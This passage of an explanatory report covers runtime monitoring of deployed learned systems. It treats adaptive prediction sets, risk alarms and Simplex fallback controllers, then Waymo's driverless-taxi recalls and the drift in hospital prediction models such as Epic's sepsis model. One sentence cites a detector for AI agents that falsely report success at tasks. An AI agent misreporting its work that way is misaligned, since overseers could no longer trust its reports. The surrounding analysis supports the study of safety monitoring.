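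They proved that after $T$ predictions the miss rate is within $(\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma)/(T\gamma)$ of the target. With these settings, the gap is at most 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. The proof makes no assumption about the data, so the guarantee holds even under concept shift. In tests on stock market volatility, the adjusted sets' miss rate stayed close to the target over two-year periods, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed sets missed far too often. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies the same update to safety analysis for robots.

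The guarantee covers the long run, not any particular day. If conditions changed so much that every set missed the true answer, the formula would need 23 misses, starting from $\alpha_t = 0.1$, to expand the set to every possible answer. With a larger step size, the sets would adapt sooner but fluctuate more. The method also needs the true answer after each prediction. Electricity demand is known the next day, but a hospital that predicts deaths within 14 days has to wait two weeks.

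### Alarms on running risk

An operator who tests a model every day at a 5% false alarm rate will sooner or later get a false alarm. Sequential tests avoid this by using bounds that hold at every step at once. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas developed such a test for the running risk, the model's average risk since release:

$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k, \qquad \text{alarm when } L_t > U + \varepsilon.$$

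$L_t$ is a lower bound on the running risk, $U$ is an upper bound on the risk under familiar conditions, and $\varepsilon$ is the increase in risk that the operator will tolerate. If $U$ is 12% and $\varepsilon$ is 5 points, the alarm goes off once the lower bound on the running error rate exceeds 17%.

A long record of low error delays the alarm. If the error rate was 10% for 1,000 batches and then jumped to 50%, the running average would take another 213 batches to pass 17%, even if the operator knew every error. Restarting the average regularly would shorten the delay, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests the running risk and aims to detect harmful shifts quickly.

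The original test needs labels. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, replace them with the model's uncertainty $u = 1-\max_c p(c\mid x)$, and they let the model change as it adapts. When each answer is simply right or wrong, their bound amounts to

$$\bar R_t \;\ge\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Pr(u_k>\lambda_k) \;-\; \Pr(u_0>\lambda_0 \text{ and the answer is right}).$$

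The second probability comes from labelled familiar data. Suppose the model was uncertain but right on 6% of that data, and is now uncertain on 30% of its inputs. The lower bound on its error rate is then 24%. Methods such as Tent raise a model's confidence, so the monitor recalculates the threshold $\lambda_k$ for each adapted model, using 1,000 labelled familiar examples.

The bound assumes that any increase in uncertain but correct answers during use is no larger than the increase in confident errors. Checking this requires labels from the new conditions. Even when the assumption holds, it protects only against false alarms. If a model becomes confidently wrong, the bound remains true but may be too low to trigger an alarm.

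Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods. Under strong image noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for all four. It raised no alarm on familiar images, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the limit. When they deliberately set Tent's learning rate so high that it gave every image the same label, the monitor detected the failure soon afterwards.

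Uncertainty did not work as a measure for methods that adapt only a network's last layer, and the alarm failed under severe shifts. The distance to the nearest class's typical features worked better. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may still be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

For machines, engineers can often define danger directly, without measuring how unfamiliar the situation is. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the standard design, called Simplex. A complex primary controller that nobody has fully verified proposes an action $u_{\mathrm{des}}$. A monitor predicts the state $F(x,u_{\mathrm{des}})$ that would follow, and a switch chooses the action to carry out:

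$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\mathrm{des}} & \text{if } F(x,u_{\mathrm{des}}) \in \mathcal{C}_S\\ u_b & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$u_b$ is the action of a simple backup controller. The safe set $\mathcal{C}_S$ contains the states from which the backup can keep the system out of danger indefinitely. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is already outside the safe set before it crashes, because it cannot stop in time. If a car can brake at $a$ metres per second squared and the wall is $d$ metres away, its speed $v$ is safe when $v^2 \le 2ad$. With $a = 6$ and $d = 50$, the highest safe speed is 88 kilometres per hour.

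This design protected an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then levelled the wings, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Whatever the cause of the dive, the system only had to predict whether its own escape manoeuvre would still clear the terrain.

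The trigger has to be late enough for pilots to accept it and early enough to work. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot thought that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

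A manoeuvre that takes a second or two leaves no time to consult a person. A system that asks for help therefore needs something safe to do while it waits. Ground vehicles can often stop, aeroplanes can circle, and spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot that chooses between several backup controllers according to context. This enlarges the region in which the unverified controller can operate.

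### How many alarms are false

Most driving, diagnosis and conversation is ordinary, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service makes 100,000 decisions a day, of which 1 in 1,000 involves a novel condition. A detector catches 90% of the novel cases and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones. It raises 90 real alarms and 999 false ones, so about 92% of its alarms are false. If a person needs five minutes for each, the service needs 12 people a day working eight-hour shifts with no breaks. Other thresholds might give these results:

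| Novel cases caught | Ordinary cases flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Shifts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 98% | 54 |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 92% | 12 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 100 | 67% | 2 |

The last setting needs few staff but misses half the novel cases. Precision is higher when problems are more common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents that wrongly report success at a task. When it flagged 10% of the agents' runs, half of the flags were correct, so at least 5% of all runs had this fault.

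Staffing based on daily averages would also be too low at peak times, because novel cases tend to arrive together. With the middle setting, an ordinary hour brings about 45 alarms, which four people can handle. If a citywide event made a fifth of that hour's decisions novel, there would be about 783 alarms, which would require 65 people. A surge like this overloaded Waymo's queue of confirmation requests during the San Francisco power cut.

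### Can monitoring replace advance verification?

Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when they change the primary controller, because the guarantee depends only on the monitor, the switch and the backup. That is a major advantage for learned controllers, which change often. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems makes the guarantee depend on the primary controller as well.

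The monitor and backup still have to be verified in advance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes runtime assurance as using the results of earlier testing, which supplies the thresholds, and earlier verification, which supplies the monitors and safety constraints. Those results can be wrong in a novel condition. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall on ice that allows braking at only 1 metre per second squared. It can stop in time from at most 36 kilometres per hour, but a monitor set for a dry road will still allow 88, a speed from which the car would need 300 metres to stop.

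The design also suits some tasks much better than others. Engineers can define a crash into the ground for an aircraft monitor, but nobody has an equally simple test for a wrong diagnosis, and withholding a diagnosis can itself harm the patient. The monitor for a task like diagnosis is usually another learned model, whose detection rate is measured on kinds of novelty the testers already knew about. In Feng and colleagues' results, detection rates ranged from 2% to 88% depending on the kind of failure, so an average rate is a poor guide to how well a monitor will detect a new kind.

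Monitoring can still reduce the amount of testing. Suppose an aircraft's primary controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. To meet the limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours, the monitor and backup may fail in only one of every million such emergencies. By the rule of three, showing this would take three million staged emergencies without a failure. Running those in a simulator is far more practical than flying three billion hours, but the staged emergencies would have to represent those that would occur in flight. Hobbs and colleagues say runtime assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. If that controller made a dangerous error every hour, the monitor and backup could fail in only one emergency in a billion.

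A shared fault can also disable both the primary controller and its protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant copies of learned components remain vulnerable to shared faults, and *GURU* (2026) raises the same concern about identical software in nuclear plants, where the established defence is to use different designs. The F-16 system checks the subsystems it depends on, because a navigation failure could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. If it finds such a failure, it does not intervene, which prevents the fallback from causing a crash but leaves the pilot without automatic protection from one.

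## The record of driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. When a car meets something it cannot handle, it can slow down, pull over or ask staff for help. These are runtime fallbacks like those in the trials. Waymo owns every car and has to report safety defects to the government, so outsiders can follow a failure from the first incident to the repair, and sometimes to the next incident.

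### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected about 130,000 customers, beginning at 1:09 p.m. and peaking two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

Waymo's engineers had planned for unlit traffic lights. A Waymo car treats one as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. It also occasionally requests confirmation from a human before proceeding, a precaution from the early days of the service. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals during the outage, but that they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars stood still while they waited for answers, which made the traffic jams worse.

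*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes a ride in which the car drove normally through a quiet area, then stopped at a busy junction where the lights were out and many people had been crossing. The passenger, Michele Riva, tried for about three minutes to reach customer support, then gave up and walked home.

Long delays build up when requests arrive even slightly faster than staff can answer them. If ten staff members each answer one request a minute and twelve requests arrive every minute, 120 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the next car will wait 12 minutes. A test of one car at one unlit junction would not have revealed the fault, which arose because too many cars needed the same staff at once. Elon Musk said that the outage had not affected Tesla's taxis, but Tesla's cars in San Francisco had human drivers, so none of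 them had to wait for help.

As the outage continued, city officials asked residents to stay off the streets. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves. The pause removed every street from the operational design domain for a day. Service resumed on Sunday, after most of the power had returned. As a lasting change, Waymo updated its software to give the cars context about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also means a person checks fewer crossings. Waymo announced the update three days after the power cut, too early to show how the cars would cope with another one.

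Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable". Two months earlier, the law professor Matthew Wansley and co-authors had proposed that regulators require taxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. A simulated citywide outage would probably have exposed the backlog if it had included the whole fleet and the people who answer its requests.

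### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The water was too deep to drive through. The car detected that the water might be too deep and slowed down, but it kept going.

Waymo described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. A recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect and a plan to correct it, and it does not necessarily require the cars to go back to a garage. Waymo had changed all 3,791 cars on the day of the incident, four days before it decided on a recall.

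Waymo narrowed the operational design domain by using weather controls and revised maps to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. Applying this limit still requires context, because someone or something has to recognise that the risk is high. A burst water main on a dry day could flood a road that the weather controls leave open, and a car that reached it would have the same driving software as before. On 11 May, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the final remedy, which the company was still developing. These documents date from the first weeks after the incident, so they cannot show whether the problem came back.

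An evaluation that scored the car only on whether it recognised deep water would have counted this case as a success.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, and the company tried all three kinds of response. The spring entries below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn entries come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), which draw on a later recall report.

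| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, installed new software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
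| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, and Waymo then left freeways nationwide |

After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo relied partly on better information about closures as context, which would help a car that had missed a sign. But Waymo attributed the May incidents to cars that failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A car that puts avoiding another hazard ahead of staying out of a closed lane can drive into the lane even with accurate information about the closure.

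The June recall changed the cars' software. Waymo decided on the recall on 8 June. *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the letter of acknowledgement from the regulator, NHTSA, gives 12 June as the date Waymo reported it. The new version recognised roadworks better, gave them priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be among them. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks better and let staff give more remote help. By 29 June, every car that could run without a driver had the new software, but cars were entering closed lanes again in October.

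Accounts differ on whether the update of 6 November also failed. The recall report records three cars in closed lanes on 9 November, after the update. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes a state official who dated an incident with three cars on Route 101 to 5 November, before the update. If these were the same three cars and the official's date is right, they are no evidence that the update failed. But the recall report is more detailed, and the official may have given the wrong date, or there may have been two incidents with three cars each. Wilkins quotes the update's purpose as being to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", which suggests that it was meant more to keep cars away from closures than to improve how they drove near them.

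Another incident involved a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them to make room for work on the road ahead. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car does this by zigzagging slowly across every lane with its lights on. A Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass the police and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it. Hogan did not know what a traffic break was when first encountering one, but slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. A driver who does not understand a situation can often stay safe by following someone who does, and the Waymo car could have done this by staying behind the police.

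California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit on 11 November and announced a freeway ban on 17 November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to the company's freeway rides in the state that year. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that, to return, Waymo will have to prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions. In practice, the proof will cover only the scenes that someone chose to test.

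On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of its whole fleet, 4,488 vehicles, over the closed-lane problem. At the end of the month it was still working on a permanent remedy. Meanwhile, restricting the cars to a smaller domain is the only response that works by logic alone, because a car that never drives on a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. But the restriction makes trips longer, and the cars gain no further experience of driving alone among roadworks, although Waymo plans to continue freeway tests with a specialist on board. The boundary can also cause trouble. Hogan asks what a car should do if police divert it onto a highway it is not allowed to use.

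### Police officers and school buses

When traffic lights fail, police often direct traffic by hand, as they did during the San Francisco power cut. A car must then follow the officer instead of its usual rule for unlit signals. The second recall of 19 November, which covered the same 4,488 vehicles, concerned cars that obeyed an officer at first and then moved off too early.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. A car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The instruction to stop still applied even though the car could no longer detect the officer. To handle this, a system has to remember an instruction after losing sight of the person who gave it, and also recognise when the instruction no longer applies, so that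 the car doesn't block the junction after the officer has left.

Waymo responded with new software, which it had installed before it filed the recall. Claims Journal reports that the update was completed on 6 November, while 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the recalled cars as those with software older than an update of 17 September. Both dates could be right if the new version first appeared in September and reached the last cars in November. It is too early to tell whether the repair works.

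An earlier recall gives some reason for caution. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. As with the officer, the cars responded correctly at first but drove on too soon. By the time Waymo filed the report in December 2025, every affected car had new software. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the repair had failed, after numerous incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. Most of these violations came after the date Waymo gave for deploying the repair.

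So the problem came back. The update may still have lowered the rate of violations, since the cars have been running with it for almost a year, and even a lower rate can add up to more violations over a longer period. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update.

### Crash rates and the 275 million miles

Over the same period, Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. Rivers reports the company's claim that they had 95% fewer serious crashes. In July 2026, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research organisation, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The institute's figures also include less serious crashes, so both percentages could be right.

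The results differed between cities, so a fleet's overall figure depends on where it drives. Suppose a fleet has 1 crash per million miles in one city, where human drivers have 5, and 2 crashes per million miles in another, where human drivers have 2.5. If the fleet drives 90% of its miles in the first city, its overall crash rate is 77% below the human rate for the same mix of cities. If it expands until half its miles are in the second city, the reduction shrinks to 60%, even though its cars drive as well as before. A company that keeps adding cities therefore cannot assume that its overall figure will stay the same. A city considering driverless taxis learns more from results in similar places than from the national average.

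By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has now driven almost that far, which once seemed impractical, but the total does not mean that the company has passed the test.

A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. At the human death rate used in the calculation, about three deaths would be expected over 271 million miles, and chance could easily make it one or five. The human rate also covers every kind of American road, while Waymo operates in particular cities and began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

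The calculation also assumes that one unchanged system drives the whole distance. Waymo changed its software repeatedly, including to repair the faults described above. If a fleet drives a million miles a day and receives a new version every month, no version drives more than about 30 million miles. Even if nobody died, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the death rate at 10 per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. Miles driven by earlier versions count only if no update made the cars less safe.

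Crashes are common enough that most of this difficulty disappears. Over the same 30 million miles, a fleet with the institute's rate for Waymo would have about 38 crashes, and human drivers would have about 122. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap. A developer can therefore show within a month that a new version crashes less often than people do in the places where it drives. For deaths and other events that happen once in tens of millions of miles, most of the evidence will always come from software no longer in use.

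### How a safer fleet can still fail

An average gives little weight to rare conditions. Suppose Waymo's cars have 1.2 crashes per million miles on 999 out of every 1,000 miles. On the remaining mile, in conditions that nobody planned for, suppose they crash 20 times as often as an average human driver, or about 81 times per million miles. The overall rate is

$$0.999 \times 1.2 + 0.001 \times 81.2 \approx 1.28$$

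which matches the institute's figure. A fleet could therefore have 68% fewer crashes than people overall and still be far more dangerous than people in some of the situations it meets. The invented numbers do not show that Waymo's cars are like this, only that the average cannot rule it out.

The fleet's failures also come in clusters, because every car runs much the same software. On the recall forms for floods and for roadworks, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. The 13 incidents it listed in the spring happened on three days, with seven on one of them. If one Waymo car misreads a row of cones, the cars behind it are likely to make the same mistake until someone steps in, whereas a human driver may correctly read cones that the driver ahead misread. A city that replaced most of its drivers with such a fleet might have fewer crashes in a normal week but still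 come to a standstill in an emergency.

On the institute's figures, every million miles that people travel by Waymo instead of driving themselves avoids about 2.8 crashes, so taking the whole fleet off the road over a few closed lanes would probably cause more harm than it prevented. That is a good reason not to ban the taxis altogether, but a weaker objection to the freeway ban, which leaves them running on ordinary streets. Judging the freeway ban requires separate crash rates for freeways and for the streets that the cars now use instead, which cannot be worked out from the overall average. The closed-lane incidents in the November recall caused no collisions or injuries, so they did not add to the crash rate, but the regulator was concerned that a car might hit construction workers in future.

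### What the incident reports leave out

A recall report lists failures but not successes. Waymo listed 13 incidents over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. The autumn rate is slightly lower, but the two are hard to compare because the spring report also mentions "other events" that it does not count, and Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of that period. Nobody outside the company knows how many closed lanes the cars met in either season, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the cars failed. There is also no human figure for comparison, because people who drive into a closed lane and leave it without crashing rarely appear in any record.

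The reports also contain little about causes. In both spring recalls, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank. The account of the May incidents gives the cause as wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the roadworks, which are different faults and need different repairs. More training images might help if the cars failed to recognise the cones, but would do little if the cars recognised them and drove between them anyway. An outsider needs to know which fault occurred to predict how the cars will respond to the next unfamiliar layout.

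Crash statistics also leave out the harm caused by delays. A taxi that waits at an unlit junction for ten minutes may delay an ambulance without hitting anyone. Waymo's cars made traffic jams worse during the power cut, and a crash rate would not include those jams.

Restricting where the taxis drive makes their record even harder to interpret. As long as Waymo keeps its cars away from roads that might flood, a year without a flooded taxi could mean that the restrictions work or that there was little rain. It would not show whether the cars had learned to stop for deep water, because they would rarely have encountered any.

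## The record of hospital prediction models

A hospital has to treat whoever arrives, whereas Waymo can keep its cars off a difficult road. Hospitals also keep records of every patient, so researchers can count a model's successes as well as its failures. Nobody outside Waymo can count how often its cars succeed or fail at closed lanes.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that Epic did not have to submit the model for review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices.

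In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their hospital. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays, yet missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In 183 cases, or about one in every 38 stays with an alert, it flagged a patient with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

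Differences between the patients may explain only part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A model whose score rises once a doctor has ordered antibiotics can do well on Epic's test even if the doctor learns nothing new from it. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis that didn't matter to hospitals or patients.

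Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score:

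| Health system | AUROC | Threshold needed (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But a hospital could not safely copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last column covers patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable. Counting those patients as missed would lower the share of cases caught at Michigan from 60% to 42%.

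*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) examined outside tests of five Epic models and found performance lower and more variable than Epic had reported. In a statement that Vaidya quotes, Epic replied that most of those tests were of first-generation models, and that it already advises customers to validate and customise models locally.

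### COVID-19 and the sepsis alert

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the original Epic sepsis alert. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had changed both the patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that had previously suggested a bacterial infection could now mean COVID-19. A coronavirus test result would have been useful context, but no model trained on records from before the pandemic could have learned what it meant.

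After nurses complained of too many alerts, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted them in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Between three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of the rise occurred because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, which removed many patients who were unlikely to set off an alert. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, so the share would have risen to 14% even if alerts had stayed at 953 a day. Cancelled surgery alone cannot explain the change, because alerts also rose to 1,363 a day.

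The count does not measure how many of the extra alerts were wrong. COVID-19 patients were often severely ill, and some alerts may have correctly identified people in danger. But hospitals had designed their response to the alert around bacterial sepsis, so a correct warning could still have led staff to the wrong treatment.

Finlayson and colleagues distinguish between changes in patients, in clinical behaviour and in technology. New payment rules can lead doctors to record sepsis more often, even if no more patients have it. A more sensitive laboratory test can change what a result means, and a software update can change the definition of an input. Any of these can alter a model's alerts or its measured accuracy. The causes can also be linked. For example, the decision to cancel surgery was a change in clinical behaviour that also changed which patients were in the beds.

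### Drift in two health systems

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, scores more than five million patients for their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020. The share of patients in the highest-scoring tenth who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while the model's AUROC stayed stable.

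The reason is mostly arithmetic. Call that share the precision. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{share of cases caught}\times\text{share of patients who are cases}}{\text{share of patients flagged}}.$$

The model always flagged 10% of patients and caught about 48% of cases in both years, but the share of patients who were cases fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. That drop alone would have lowered its precision to about 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues also retrained the model without the inputs that had changed most, but it drifted just as much.

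It is less clear why there were fewer cases. Some people stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic, and a veteran who was as ill as before but stayed at home would count as a false alarm. The drop would then reflect a change in practice rather than better health. But about two-thirds of the loss in precision came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, and most of the 90 days after December 2019 had passed before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. Something else, perhaps a change in how the hospitals recorded admissions, may have contributed.

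In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2016 and 2017 records from an emergency department in Perth, Australia, to predict which patients would need a bed. They then ran it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The model's ranking of patients was also stable, with an average AUROC of 0.875, slightly higher than in training, but its forecast of the number of beds needed was wrong by an average of 7.4 a day.

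The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The department saw about 208 patients a day, so if the model overestimated every patient's chance of admission by 3.6 percentage points, it would forecast 7.4 beds too many without changing the ranking. Retraining every three or six months cut the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds, with no clear difference between the two schedules. The error still grew over the years, possibly because each retraining used all the old records, which gave little weight to recent changes.

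### Late outcomes and predictions that change them

The Perth department learns soon after a patient arrives whether they need a bed, but the Veterans Health Administration has to wait 90 days for its outcomes. If its model went wrong on 1 January, the agency would not have complete outcomes for that day's patients until April, and could not start retraining before then. Alert counts are available immediately, which is how Michigan's nurses noticed a problem within weeks.

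Comparing predictions with later outcomes is not always a fair test of a model, because doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 of those cases. Only 20% of the alerts then appear correct, instead of 40%, and an analyst might recommend scrapping the model even though its alerts led to the treatment that prevented those cases.

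Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction:

$$\text{true precision} = \text{observed precision} - \frac{\text{change in the case rate that the model caused}}{\text{share of patients flagged}}.$$

In the example, the model lowered the case rate by 2 percentage points and flagged 10% of patients, so the prevented cases equal 20% of flagged patients. Adding this to the observed precision of 20% gives a true precision of 40%. In simulations the correction closely recovered the true values, while uncorrected precision was off by as much as 65%. But someone has to estimate how many cases the treatment prevented, which requires knowing every important reason doctors treat some patients and not others. Hospitals could instead hide the scores of randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy on those patients. Ansari and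 colleagues warn that this may put them at risk once doctors rely on the scores.

Acting on predictions can also make a harmful model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that stops offering radiotherapy to every patient with a certain end-stage cancer and reserves it for those whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose that, with radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing tumours survived six months, and that only 30% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long without it. If the two groups are equal in size, the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because patients who would have benefited from radiotherapy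 are dying without it.

The sepsis model could influence its own test in a third way, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert might prompt both. They found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. A more direct check is to randomise hospitals or wards to use a model or not, as *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) recommends. Comparing patient outcomes between the two groups then shows whether the model helps, which its accuracy cannot establish.

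### Change plans approved in advance

A manufacturer that improves an approved medical device may have to apply to the FDA again. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains an optional alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device and can later make the changes it describes without another application.

A plan has three parts. The first lists each intended modification and the performance it should achieve. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and introduce the update for each modification. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. For example, the maker of a program that detects fractures might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner, and promise to release the update only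 if it finds at least 95% of the fractures in 1,000 new scans and does no worse than before on scans from the old scanners.

If the retrained program found only 93%, the change would fall outside the plan, even though the plan lists it. A change that the plan does not mention, or one tested by a different method, would also fall outside it. The manufacturer would then have to follow the ordinary rules, which usually require a new application. Changes must also stay within the device's intended use, as Healthcare Dive notes, so the fracture program could not start detecting tumours.

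Such a plan is of limited help with novel conditions, because the manufacturer must describe the change and its test in advance. A general promise to retrain on recent patients could cover a new disease, but the test would show little about how the model handles that disease unless the test data included people who had it. The plan also covers only the manufacturer's changes to the model, and a model can become less accurate without being changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

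### Recurring local validation

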